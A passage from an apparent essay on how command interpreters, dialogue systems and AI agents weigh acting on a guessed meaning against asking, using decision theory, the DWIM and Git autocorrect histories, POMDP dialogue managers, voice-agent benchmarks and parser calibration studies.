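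More data of the same kind will not help if the channel model omits a type of error. If one command in 5,000 goes to the wrong machine, as the GitLab engineer's did, the average deletion has at most a 99.98% chance of being the intended one, even if a model of typing slips gives it 99.999%. At h = 999, the risk of using the wrong machine alone justifies asking before each deletion, and the question should name the machine.

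The size of the loss belongs in the utilities and should not affect the posterior. Destructive commands often do have low priors, since people rarely want to erase a whole disk, and a designer can estimate how rarely by counting. But a designer can easily make the mistake of lowering the prior further because erasing a disk would be terrible.

Suppose backup-2 can't be restored once deleted, but backup-3 can. As a precaution, a designer divides the prior probability of "delete backup-2" by 1,000. When a user types that command, the posterior for backup-3 is 98%. Deleting backup-3 is harmless, so the assistant misreads the command and deletes it without asking, although about 95% of people who type this command in this situation want backup-2 deleted. The designer wanted the assistant to ask more questions, and raising h would have achieved that.

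### "Do What I Mean"

Programmers had software that acted on guesses about their commands some thirty years before LookOut. Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", for a version of the programming language Lisp at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. In 1972 he moved to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where he continued to develop that version of Lisp under the name Interlisp. Teitelman's 2008 memoir, *History of Interlisp*, dates DWIM to 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates it to 1968.

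Teitelman recalls being irritated when a Fortran compiler reported that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. If the compiler could identify the word he meant, he thought, it should have accepted the word and carried on. Later, while working at a teletype whose keys stuck and doubled his letters, he realised that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he meant without knowing what the program was for.

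When Lisp encountered an undefined name, DWIM searched a list of names suited to the context and measured how far each differed from what the user had typed. Common typing errors, such as a doubled letter or two swapped letters, counted as small differences. If the best match was close enough, DWIM substituted it, printed a message and continued. Otherwise, it displayed the match and prompted the user to confirm it. If the user didn't respond, DWIM eventually chose yes or no based on how close the match was. People would start a computation, go for coffee, and return to find that it had finished and that DWIM had made several corrections.

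DWIM could therefore act or ask, as LookOut could, but it chose mainly by how similar two names were. Similarity is a rough substitute for a channel model and doesn't measure the damage a wrong correction might do. Xerox PARC's *DWIM*, the Interlisp manual's chapter on the program, describes two modes that gave users some control. "Cautious" mode asked before most corrections, and "trusting" mode made most of them without asking. Cautious mode was the initial setting, but even there, DWIM normally went ahead with a spelling correction if the user didn't respond. For expressions typed for immediate execution, DWIM always behaved as if it were in trusting mode, except for a few kinds of correction.

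The manual defends this policy by arguing that a wrong guess made little extra work for the user. DWIM stepped in only after an error, when the user would have had to intervene anyway. If it guessed wrong, the user could interrupt the computation, reverse the change with the UNDO command and make the right correction by hand. In the terms used above, h was close to 0, so DWIM was right to act even on fairly weak guesses. The manual concedes one exception, a correction that starts a destructive computation and loses information before the user can stop it, but adds, "We have not yet had such an incident occur." Xerox PARC printed the same sentence in the 1983 edition.

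DWIM did check for side effects in one situation. After repairing a misplaced clause in a conditional expression, it sometimes had to evaluate part of the code again. It asked first, unless it could establish from a list of safe functions that repeating the evaluation would do no harm. A similar check on corrected commands would have dealt with most of the manual's exception.

It is unclear how often DWIM guessed right. According to the manual, it "almost never mistakenly corrects an error", but *DWIM*, an entry in the online computing dictionary FOLDOC, describes a program so closely fitted to Teitelman's own typing that it often mangled other people's typos. Some users called it "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". Neither source gives counts, but a channel model based on one typist would probably work less well for others.

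### The story of "delete *$"

FOLDOC also describes a case where the manual's exception occurred. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at PARC. A colleague typed "delete *$" to remove old backup files, which the local editor named with a dollar sign at the end. There were none, so DWIM reported that it could not find "*$", interpreted the command as "delete *", and started deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

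The evidence for this is thin. FOLDOC took the story from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, and gives neither the victim's name nor a date, and no witness is known. The DWIM entries in the Jargon File's 1983 text and in version 2.1.1, from June 1990, don't include the story, so it was added later, at least seven years after the Interlisp manual reported no such incident. Teitelman's memoir doesn't mention it either, although he admits that some people reviled DWIM. The story could still be true, since the incident may have happened after 1983, or in a command interpreter that the manual wasn't referring to.

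True or not, the story illustrates two separate errors, the first of which is about probability. "Delete all the backup files" is a sensible command even when there are none to delete. DWIM treated the lack of matching files as proof of a typo and, like the newswire corrector, did not allow for the possibility that the user meant what he typed. The editor added a dollar sign to the name of every backup file, so people at PARC must have wanted "delete *$" far more often than "delete *". A system that compared posteriors would have kept the literal reading and deleted nothing.

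The other error concerns the harm a wrong guess can do. Removing the last character from "delete *$" is no bigger a change than removing it from IPLUSS, which DWIM corrected to the addition function IPLUS. Wrongly guessing IPLUS produces a wrong sum, but wrongly guessing "delete *" can empty a disk. Even if "delete *" had been 99% likely, a loss of 999 for a wrong guess would have made the expected loss from guessing about 10, a hundred times the loss from asking a question.

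### Git's delay and prompt

Git, a program developers use to track changes to code, also corrects mistyped commands, but more conservatively. According to Git's documentation, it offers a correction only if it finds exactly one valid command similar to the typo. By default, it shows the suggestion and runs nothing. A setting called help.autoCorrect lets users have Git run the correction at once, run it after a delay, or ask for confirmation first, or they can turn suggestions off. In the example in *Git*, a guide to the setting, typing "git comit" in prompt mode brings up "Run 'commit' instead", and the default answer is no, whereas DWIM's usual default for spelling corrections was yes.

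Users have misunderstood the setting because Git measures the delay in tenths of a second, while many settings in other software use 1 to mean "on". Scott Chacon explains on the blog of the software company GitButler that a user who entered 1 to turn the feature on was asking Git to wait a tenth of a second and then run its best guess. That is too little time to read a warning. Chacon thinks the prompt suits most people. In the Git mailing list's *help* thread about the problem, a developer called the choice of unit a mistake and welcomed a patch that made 1 mean "immediate". Git's documentation now gives 1 that meaning.

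A delay before acting gives the user a chance to object and treats silence as a yes. It is a minor inconvenience when the guess is right, but it protects only people who are watching the screen, which excludes DWIM's users when they were on coffee breaks. Suppose an assistant facing the permanent deletion announced "Deleting backup-2 in two seconds", and one user in five missed the message. The expected loss from guessing would fall from 47 to about 9, still more than 90 times the loss from asking a question and waiting for an answer.

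Git's setting also applies the same delay to every corrected command. A typo for "status", which only displays information, is delayed as long as a typo for "clean", which can delete files that Git isn't tracking. A user who wants time to cancel a mistaken "clean" therefore has to wait for a corrected "status" too.

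## Misheard and mistyped requests, from dialogue systems to voice agents

A typing slip usually leaves most of a command intact, but a speech recogniser can return words that barely resemble what the person said. Carnegie Mellon University's telephone travel system once asked a caller for a full name and transcribed the answer as "Athens in Akron". It then asked whether the caller wanted Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. The caller said "neither", heard the same question again, and gave in and said "Georgia". When the system began booking a flight from Athens, the caller started over, and the system transcribed "Hamilton, Ontario" as "Hilton Ontario".

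Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, uses this call to show how a single wrong transcript can derail a conversation when the system treats it as fact. Recognisers of the time got 20% to 30% of answers wrong on all but trivial tasks. His figures for three systems that AT&T ran commercially separate two sources of error, callers who said something outside the recogniser's vocabulary and answers that it knew but got wrong:

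| Question | Possible answers | Answers within the vocabulary | Of those, recognised correctly | All answers recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 92.3% | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| City and state | about 30,000 | 91.0% | 85.1% | 77.6% |
| "How may I help you?" | about 250 | 86.8% | 89.5% | 77.7% |

When callers were asked a yes-or-no question to settle a doubt, the recogniser was almost perfect if they said yes or no. But about 8% of the time the question failed because the recogniser received something else, such as a change of subject, a remark to a co-worker or a noisy television. Recognisers also gave each result a confidence score, but any cut-off accepted some wrong results and rejected some correct ones.

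### A probability for every request

From about 2000, several research groups built dialogue systems that did not commit to one transcript. They modelled a conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that must act repeatedly without seeing the true state. In a booking system, the state includes the trip the caller wants. The actions are what the system can say or do, such as asking for a city, confirming it or issuing a ticket, and the observations are the recogniser's outputs. A reward function scores each action in each state, adding points for issuing the right ticket and subtracting them for the wrong one.

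Since the system cannot see the caller's goal, it keeps a probability for every possible goal. This set of probabilities is its belief state. Write b(z) for the current probability of request z, a for the system's last action, and u for the recogniser's output. After each turn, the new probability of request z′ is:

b′(z′) ∝ P(u | z′, a) × Σ P(z′ | z, a) × b(z)

The sum runs over all requests z and allows for callers who change their minds. If nobody does, it reduces to b(z′), and the formula is Bayes' rule with the last turn's posterior as the new prior. The first factor is the channel model, which depends on what the system has just asked. In Williams and Steve Young's 2007 version, this model combines the chance that a caller with this goal would give a certain answer with the chance that the recogniser would turn that answer into u. People rarely give a city when asked for their full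 name, so such a system would have had good grounds for treating "Athens in Akron" as a possible mishearing.

The observation can also be a ranked list of transcripts from the recogniser, each with a confidence score, such as "Book a flight to Austin" at 0.80 and "Need a flight to Boston" at 0.05. Lower entries matter most when the user repeats a request. Suppose a caller names one of three equally likely cities, and the first list gives Austin 0.5, Boston 0.4 and Dallas 0.1. The caller repeats the city, and the second list gives Dallas 0.5, Boston 0.4 and Austin 0.1. If the scores are calibrated and the errors in the two lists are independent, multiplying each city's scores and normalising gives Boston 62% and the other two 19% each. A system that kept only the top transcript from each list would have discarded Boston both times.

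### How a second hearing changes the best action

LookOut weighed acting against asking for one decision at a time. A POMDP extends the comparison to the rest of the conversation. The value of taking action a at belief b is:

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ × Σ P(u | b, a) × max Q(b′, a′)

R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward. The sum covers everything the recogniser might return next, and the maximum picks the best next action a′ at the updated belief b′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

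Suppose a caller is equally likely to want a flight to Austin or Boston, and the recogniser gets the city right 80% of the time. Williams's example gives 10 points for the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 for each question. For simplicity, let the discount factor γ be 1. If the recogniser returns "Boston", there is an 80% chance that the caller wants Boston, so issuing the ticket at once has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.

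The system could instead confirm by asking the caller to say the city again. The second hearing matches the first with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The odds on Boston then rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, and the ticket is worth about 8.8. With probability 0.32 the second hearing is "Austin". The two hearings cancel out, and the system has to pay for another question, which returns it to 80% for one city or the other. If V is the value of confirming at 80%, then

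V = −1 + 0.68 × 8.82 + 0.32 × (V − 1)

which gives V ≈ 6.9. Confirming therefore beats issuing the ticket after one hearing. After two matching hearings, a third is worth only about 8.0 against 8.8 for the ticket, so the system should issue it.

Now suppose a system keeps one city in memory and replaces it whenever a new transcript arrives. Because it discards the first transcript's evidence, it is still right only 80% of the time after the second, so asking lowers its expected reward from 6 to 5.

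These calculations assume, as Williams and Young's model does, that the recogniser's errors are independent. But the caller's accent and the bad line stay the same, so the recogniser may well make the same error twice. If a recogniser that got the city wrong once repeats the mistake 60% of the time, the probability of Boston after two matching hearings is only 84%. Asking the caller to spell the city would probably give the system more information than asking them to repeat it.

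Williams compares the POMDP in simulation with a system that learned from the same rewards but tracked only one hypothesis about the caller's goal, updating it with each recognition result. The task was slightly larger, with three cities and six possible trips. Both systems did worse as recognition errors became more common, but the POMDP's lead grew. It also beat three hand-written strategies of the kinds that commercial systems used. The simulated recogniser returned one transcript with no confidence score, so the advantage came from tracking uncertainty across turns and planning for it. The test favoured the POMDP, though, because the simulator made errors uniformly at random, which matched the POMDP's error model.

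### Too many requests to plan for

Even this toy system had 1,944 states, the product of 6 trips, 9 dialogue histories, 18 things the caller might have said and a two-valued marker for the first turn. With the 30,000 places in AT&T's city recogniser, there would be about 900 million pairs of origin and destination, not counting dates.

Planning is harder than storage, because the system needs a good action for every belief it might reach. In *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2001) modelled a guide to Beijing's Forbidden City that could show visitors a hall or a gate, or tell them its height or size. The model's 40 states combined eight possible intentions with five conditions of the system, such as a faulty microphone or overheard speech. It had 18 actions and 25 observations. A two-step plan specifies an action to take now and an action for each of the 25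 possible observations that might follow, so there are 18²⁶ such plans, or about 4 × 10³². None of the exact algorithms the researchers tried could solve the problem, even though such algorithms discard plans that are never best.

The researchers therefore compared approximations. The simplest method tracked the probabilities but ignored future uncertainty, planning as though the true state would be visible. In 10,000 simulated steps it never asked a visitor to repeat or state a request, because under that assumption the information would arrive without asking. It gave 1,383 right responses and earned 5,454 points. The best approximation, which planned from a sample of possible beliefs, asked such questions 3,545 times, gave 3,952 right responses and earned 28,986 points.

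Later systems reduced the problem in other ways. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, grouped states into partitions so their system could track many requests as one. Lison (2013), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, reduced what a system had to learn about its users. His robot obeyed spoken commands to walk about and carry objects, a task with 2,112 states. He replaced a standard model of the users' behaviour, which had 228 parameters, with six rules and 14 parameters. One rule stated that users asked to confirm something they don't want will say no with some probability, which the system had to learn. The version with rules learned faster in simulation, but designers had to write such rules for each task. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*,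 still describe exact representation and planning as computationally intractable.

### One transcript, or none

Language models can write a call to a software tool for almost any request, so developers no longer need to list every request in advance. In some voice agents, called cascades, a recogniser turns speech into text and passes it to the model. If the recogniser passes on only its best transcript, the model doesn't receive the alternatives, including Boston, which was second on both lists in the example above. Other models take the audio directly, so there is no list of transcripts to discard, but the tool call they write still contains one city and usually no probability.

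Neither design is clearly better so far. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) had speech synthesisers read aloud 313 written requests that call for a tool, in six voices, and scored the tool calls of several models. The table gives accuracy for three of them. Its last column shows how often a model chose the right tool and fields but filled in a wrong value, among requests it got exactly right in text but wrong when it took the audio directly.

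| Model | Written request | Direct audio | Transcript first | Failures in audio due to a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 57.2% of 229 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0% | 59.2% | 58.8% | 54.3% of 254 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2% | 60.4% | 58.9% | 39.5% of 329 |

Wrong values were the largest category of failure for every model, but between a quarter and three-eighths of failures were wrong decisions about whether to call a tool at all, which better speech recognition alone might not fix. Some failures probably had nothing to do with speech. Qwen3-Omni failed in audio on 329 of 1,878 pairs, or 18%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, so it must have done better in audio than in text on many other requests. The researchers also sampled the models' outputs with some randomness where the software allowed it, so a second run on the written requests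 would have produced some failures too.

Laskar and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic voices make this an easy test of speech recognition. The models had more difficulty with vague requests than with spoken ones. When the researchers made the written requests vaguer, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell by 24.6 points, more than ten times its loss from speech.

### From a misheard digit to a dead loop

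A wrong value does more damage in a long task, because later steps depend on it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, had two copies of Qwen3-Omni talk to each other in audio. One played a customer, and the other played an agent that could look up and change records for an airline, a shop, a telephone company or a bank. The agent heard the audio directly, with no transcript in between. The researchers ran the same tasks in text and counted how often each failure occurred:

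| Failure | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong name, number or other value | 32% | 2% |
| Tool errors | 42% | 26% |
| Repeating the same failing call | 29% | 18% |

One failure often led to another. The agent misheard a digit of an order number, used the wrong number in an otherwise correct call, and got an error. It then repeated the identical call until it ran out of its 50 steps.

An agent that treated the error message as evidence that it had misheard the order number would have stopped sooner. Suppose the agent is 90% sure it has the right number, that a lookup with the right number fails one time in 100, and that a lookup with a misheard number fails 99 times in 100. After one failed lookup, the probability that the number is right is 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or about 8%. Asking the customer for the number again is then far more promising than repeating the lookup.

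Agents should sometimes repeat a failed call. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes tests in which the first tool call fails with a temporary fault, such as a timeout, and gives full credit to models that try the right call again. One small model failed 808 of these tests, and in 47% of those failures it made no second call. A timeout is about as likely with a right order number as with a wrong one, so it should barely change the posterior, whereas a "No such order" error should change it a great deal. An agent trained only to be more persistent would handle timeouts better but misheard numbers worse.

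Fan and colleagues trained their agent with a small reward for each successful tool call and a small penalty for each failed one, plus the usual reward for finishing the task. They tested it on τ-Voice, a separate benchmark with different synthetic voices and telephone-quality sound. The share of tasks it completed rose from 24% to 53%, and its rate of recovery after a mishearing rose from 42% to 62%. It learned to ask callers to spell names, to retry with a corrected spelling, and to look customers up by another detail, although the reward did not specify any of these strategies. The agent also took slightly fewer turns than before, so it did not improve just by asking more questions.

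### Typing errors and rewritten speech

Typed requests often contain errors too. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check 500 messages people had sent to chatbots. GPT-4 found typing errors, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant content in more than 40% of them. In the paper's tests, such noise and simulated recognition errors lowered ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy on exam questions by 2.5 to 8.2 points.

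Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, compared typing with speech on a larger scale. Their test suite, HIVE, alters written questions to imitate typed or spoken input. They collected about 550,000 answers from five open models on six benchmarks of arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. HIVE does not test mishearing, because its "speech" is text that a language model rewrote to sound spoken or to resemble the output of dictation software that tidies up what people say.

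| Change to the question | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speech compressed into concise written form | 24.1% |
| Speech with tighter wording, from two different rewriters | 7.0% and 8.1% |
| Conversational speech with "um" and similar fillers removed | 7.6% |
| Conversational speech | 7.4% |
| Speech in the style of a prepared talk | 4.1% |
| A random wrong letter | 5.9% |
| A neighbouring key | 5.0% |
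| Two letters swapped | 2.8% |
| A neighbouring key hit as well as the right one | 2.1% |
| A letter doubled | 1.4% |
| A missing space | 0.9% |

The spoken versions reduced performance by 9.7% on average and the keyboard errors by 3.0%. Much of the difference comes from compression, without which the spoken average is 6.8%. Compression sometimes changed the question's meaning, but performance still fell by 14.9% on compressed questions that a language model judged to have kept their meaning. If a dictation tool drops a necessary fact, the model that receives the text cannot recover it.

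Hitting a neighbouring key reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point less than typing a random letter. A language model would show this pattern if it had learned from human typing which slips are likely, because it would give more weight to words in which the mistyped letter is replaced by one next to it on the keyboard. Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that neighbouring-key errors rarely turn one plausible piece of a word into another. The difference is too small to be strong evidence for either explanation.

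Typing errors barely changed models' accuracy until they affected about 12% of words. When every word had an error, accuracy on one arithmetic benchmark fell by 30 to 40 points. Three errors in each of a fifth of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of half the words. This fits Weaver's point about redundancy, since three wrong letters leave little of a word to correct it from.

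Reasoning helped much more with typing errors than with questions rewritten as conversational speech or compressed. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 arithmetic problems, with and without written reasoning before its answer. Reasoning cut the accuracy loss from random wrong letters from 7.3 points to nothing measurable, and the loss from neighbouring keys from 6.8 points to 1.8. The loss from conversational speech fell only from 6.4 to 5.5, a difference of about one or two problems, and the loss from compression rose from 27.0 to 33.5. Hu and colleagues think reasoning helps when most of the original text fragments survive, but random wrong letters break up those fragments, and reasoning helped most with those errors. A simpler explanation is that a misspelled question still contains the information needed to work out the original, while a compressed one may not.

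The five models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and answered single questions without using tools. For agents, Zhou and colleagues found that typing errors and rewording together lowered each of 21 models' scores by less than 5 points. With only 199 original tasks, the margin of error for each model is about 7 points, so these small drops are hard to distinguish from none. Misleading descriptions of the available tools lowered scores by about 40 points on average, and temporary faults by about 30. The researchers had to use an older model, GPT-4o mini, to write the typing errors because stronger ones tended to correct them silently or refuse.

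### Slips that produce another valid request

HIVE's keyboard errors never alter numbers, and its homophone errors never alter number words, because those changes would change the right answer. HIVE therefore measures how well models tolerate errors that a careful reader could correct. A model could get a perfect score and still mishandle "delete backup-2" from someone who meant backup-3, because nothing in the request looks wrong.

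SpeechGym comes closer, because its agents mishear numbers. But its training method relies on a misheard value causing a database error, which is reasonable for long order numbers because most of them are unassigned. When both values exist, as with the two backups, the wrong call succeeds and earns the same small reward as the right one. In training, a final check of the database still catches the mistake, but a deployed agent has no record of what the customer wanted.

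The best strategy on a test of such slips depends heavily on how often they occur in it. Always overriding the words scores best if every command contains a slip, but would usually delete the wrong file if slips were as rare as in the earlier backup example. If no command contains a slip, following the words literally scores best. To measure judgement, a tester has to choose the intended commands first, corrupt them about as often as real users or recognisers do, and penalise the model for both wrong deletions and questions.

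## Checking before running: confidence in a calendar assistant's parser

A calendar assistant that may have misunderstood a request can show the user what it is about to do and ask for confirmation. To avoid asking too often, it has to identify the requests it is likely to get wrong. Elias Stengel-Eskin and Benjamin Van Durme worked on both problems at Johns Hopkins University in 2022 and 2023, using parsers that are now several generations old.

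Their main data came from SMCalFlow, a public collection of dialogues with a calendar assistant. In one of them, the user asks to remove an event on the 23rd and the assistant finds none. The user explains that the event is the annual general meeting and asks the assistant to move it to 7 May. The parser has to turn this into a program that resembles Lisp, in which each function and its arguments sit inside a pair of parentheses. Simplified, the program is:

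`(update (find-event (date 23) (subject "annual general meeting")) (start (May 7)))`

The inner part finds the meeting and the outer part moves it. The parser receives the previous turn along with the new request, because people often don't repeat what they have just said.

A neural parser writes a program one token (a small unit such as a function name, a value or a parenthesis) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate for the next token a probability and normally picks the most probable one. The assistant then has to combine dozens of these probabilities into one confidence score. Suppose 40 tokens have a probability of 0.99 each and one, the date, has 0.55. The product is 0.37, the mean is 0.98 and the minimum is 0.55. The product is the parser's probability for the whole program, but it shrinks as programs get longer, even if every step is easy. The mean stays high despite the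 doubtful date. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used the minimum because one wrong token can make the whole program wrong. The minimum is not the probability of any event, so only a test can show whether it works as a probability.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the kind of check that Kernighan and colleagues ran on their spelling corrector into one number. A tester sorts the programs into bins by confidence, measures the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

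ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here n is the number of programs and nₖ is the number in bin k. With 100 programs and three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence | Programs | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Gap × share of programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 46 (92%) | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 (60%) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
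| 0 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 (40%) | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.065. The parser is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest. These errors don't cancel because the ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. This parser is right 72% of the time overall. If it gave every program a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would be zero, but the assistant would have no idea which programs to check. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. A constant 0.72 gets a Brier score of 0.20. The parser in the table has a worse ECE than that, but its scores are more useful, and its Brier score is about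 0.16 if all programs in a bin have the same confidence.

### Good on calendars, overconfident on databases

*Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) measured calibration on four datasets. SMCalFlow and TreeDST contain requests to digital assistants, such as checking a calendar or booking a flight. Spider and CoSQL contain questions that a parser must translate into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The models included several sizes of T5 and BART, general-purpose language models that were trained further on each dataset. For the assistant requests, the paper also tested MISO, a parser designed to predict a program's structure directly.

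All the models trained on assistant requests were fairly well calibrated on individual tokens, and all those trained on database questions were substantially overconfident. The smallest T5 had an ECE of 1.27 out of 100 on SMCalFlow and 7.64 on Spider. For whole SMCalFlow programs, the minimum was a much better score than the mean for two of the three models tested:

| Confidence score | ECE for T5-large | ECE for BART-large | ECE for MISO |
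|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over tokens | 8.29 | 6.23 | 5.57 |
| Mean over tokens | 18.01 | 16.85 | 5.49 |

The best rule may be different for SQL. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, found the average the most stable choice, particularly after they excluded tokens that don't affect the result, such as extra spaces and optional keywords. Excluding them leaves fewer easily predicted tokens to raise the average and mask a doubtful column name.

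Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tested whether a lack of training data caused the overconfidence on SQL. They retrained the smallest T5 on 7,794 SMCalFlow examples, the size of Spider's training set, instead of the full 108,753. Its ECE rose from 1.27 to 2.40, still far below the 7.64 on Spider, so the amount of data explains little of the difference.

Unfamiliar wording was a better predictor. The researchers trained a small language model on each dataset's questions and used it to measure how improbable each test question's wording was. As the wording became less probable, accuracy and confidence both fell on SMCalFlow, while on Spider accuracy fell slightly and confidence rose. T5-large's ECE was also about twice as high on the hardest class of SQL queries as on the easiest. These correlations do not explain why parsers trained on SQL assigned high confidence to unfamiliar questions.

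Part of the overconfidence came from the scoring. The main test counted a program as correct only if it matched the reference program exactly, so a query with single quotation marks could fail because the reference used double ones. When the researchers ran T5-base's queries and compared the results instead, the model was much less overconfident. Some questions also had two good answers. Asked to list "the number of different series names and contents", BART counted the names and listed the contents, while the reference counted both.

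On SMCalFlow, low confidence was a good sign of error. When MISO, BART-large and T5-large all had a confidence of at least 0.86, each was right about 96% of the time. On the remaining 40% of requests, MISO was right 53% of the time, and BART-large and T5-large were right 60% to 63% of the time.

### Showing the user a paraphrase

*Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) presents DidYouMean, a system built on MISO. DidYouMean runs a program immediately if MISO's confidence is high. If confidence is low, another model translates the program back into English, and the user sees this paraphrase next to the original request. The program runs only if the user accepts the paraphrase. The system generates several paraphrases and shows the one from which MISO would be most likely to recover the same program. In a variant of the system, MISO parses the accepted paraphrase, which may lack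 the typos and odd phrasing of the original request, and the assistant runs the new program instead.

The researchers tested this on 100 programs, all with a confidence below 0.6. For each program, three paid workers read the dialogue, the request and the paraphrase, and judged whether the assistant had understood. They accepted 68 paraphrases by majority vote.

| Policy | Programs run (coverage) | Wrong | Right | Risk | F0.5 |
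|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67% | 0.38 |
| Reject if confidence is below 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Run the original program if users accept the paraphrase | 68 | 37 | 31 | 54% | 0.51 |
| Re-parse the paraphrase if users accept it | 68 | 28 | 40 | 41% | 0.62 |

Coverage is the share of requests for which the assistant runs a program, and risk is the share of those programs that are wrong. An assistant can reduce its risk to zero by never running anything, so the researchers also used a score that combines precision P, which is one minus the risk, with recall R, the share of right programs that the assistant runs:

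F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall. With the threshold, precision is 0.50 and recall is 16 out of 33, or 0.48, so F0.5 is 0.50.

F0.5 does not account for the harm a wrong program does, which can reverse the ranking. If running a wrong program does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as running a right one does good, then running none of these 100 programs is better than following any of the four policies, even with no penalty for asking questions.

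The researchers deliberately chose a hard sample, drawing ten programs from each of ten equal ranges of confidence between 0 and 0.6. A random sample would have contained few mistakes to catch, since MISO's results on the easy and hard requests above imply that it was right about 79% of the time on SMCalFlow's test set. About a third of a sample drawn this way lies above 0.40, so the threshold's low coverage mostly reflects how they chose the cases. On the ordinary test set, two-thirds of MISO's programs had a confidence of at least 0.86, and the same threshold would have let all of those through.

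The counts also give a rough check of MISO's calibration on its lowest-confidence programs. If the confidences were spread evenly, they averaged about 0.5 for programs above the threshold, and 16 of those 32 programs (50%) were right. Confidences below the threshold averaged about 0.2, and 17 of those 68 programs (25%) were right.

### When "yes" is weak evidence

Confirmation is also noisy. The workers accepted the paraphrases of 31 of the 33 correct programs, but also those of 37 of the 67 wrong ones. A "yes" therefore raised the probability that MISO's original program was correct only from 33% to 46%. A "no" was more informative, lowering it to 6%.

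Several things could have made a "yes" such weak evidence that the program was right. The paraphrasing model could leave out the detail that MISO got wrong. The workers were also judging other people's requests, and people checking their own might read more carefully or less. And because SMCalFlow programs can't be run outside the original assistant, the researchers again required an exact match with the reference, so some of the "wrong" programs may have been harmless variants. Re-parsing made up for some of the errors the workers missed, raising the number of right programs among the same 68 accepted cases from 31 to 40.

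In a follow-up with 100 new requests, whose confidences ranged from 0 to 1, workers chose from a list of paraphrases of MISO's most probable programs. The researchers added programs to each list until their confidences summed to over 0.85 or the list had ten entries. Workers could also rewrite the request, which they did seven times. In the other 93 cases, MISO's first choice was right 54 times. The workers' choices corrected 5 wrong programs but replaced 4 right ones with wrong ones, for a net gain of one.

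The problem came largely from the paraphrases, because programs with subtle differences often had nearly identical descriptions. For example, if one program moves a single weekly meeting and another moves the whole series, and both appear as "Move the team meeting to Friday", the user can only guess between them. An assistant would do better to describe only the difference ("just this week, or every week?"), but the paraphrasing model processed one program at a time, without access to the alternatives.

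### Sentences with two readings

Even a perfect parser should be unsure about some requests. If half the people who type a sentence mean one thing and half mean another, the parser should assign 50% probability to the program for each meaning. Datasets that pair every request with a single program can't show whether a parser does this.

*Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) tested seven language models on sentences that have two readings each. In "The man saw the boy with the telescope", either the man or the boy could have the telescope. In "every cow saw a dog", there may be one dog or several. The other three types were "a cow saw every dog", "Mary saw the woman and she smiled", and "the man drank and ate or swam". The researchers showed the models how to translate the parts of such sentences into logic, without an example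 of the ambiguous pattern, and checked whether both readings appeared among each model's five most probable outputs.

The models rarely produced both readings of a sentence. In 28 of the 35 combinations of model and sentence type, the model did so for none of 200 sentences, and the best result was 15%. Some models were too weak to produce either reading. GPT-3.5 translated one reading of the telescope sentences almost perfectly but never listed the other alongside it.

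Three people judged each of 80 sentences, and they disagreed on 38. Their preferences varied with the words, so they might prefer one reading of one telescope sentence and the other reading of the next. By contrast, a 16-billion-parameter Codegen model gave most sentences of the same type the same extreme probability. It often favoured the reading people favoured, but with far too much confidence about individual sentences.

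The models did much better when the prompt contained ten translated examples of the same ambiguous type. Several models changed their answers to match the proportion of examples showing each reading, most closely for the two kinds of cow sentence, so the examples in effect set the prior. An assistant could learn a user's habits this way, but examples from someone with different habits would mislead it just as easily.

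### Newer models and database questions

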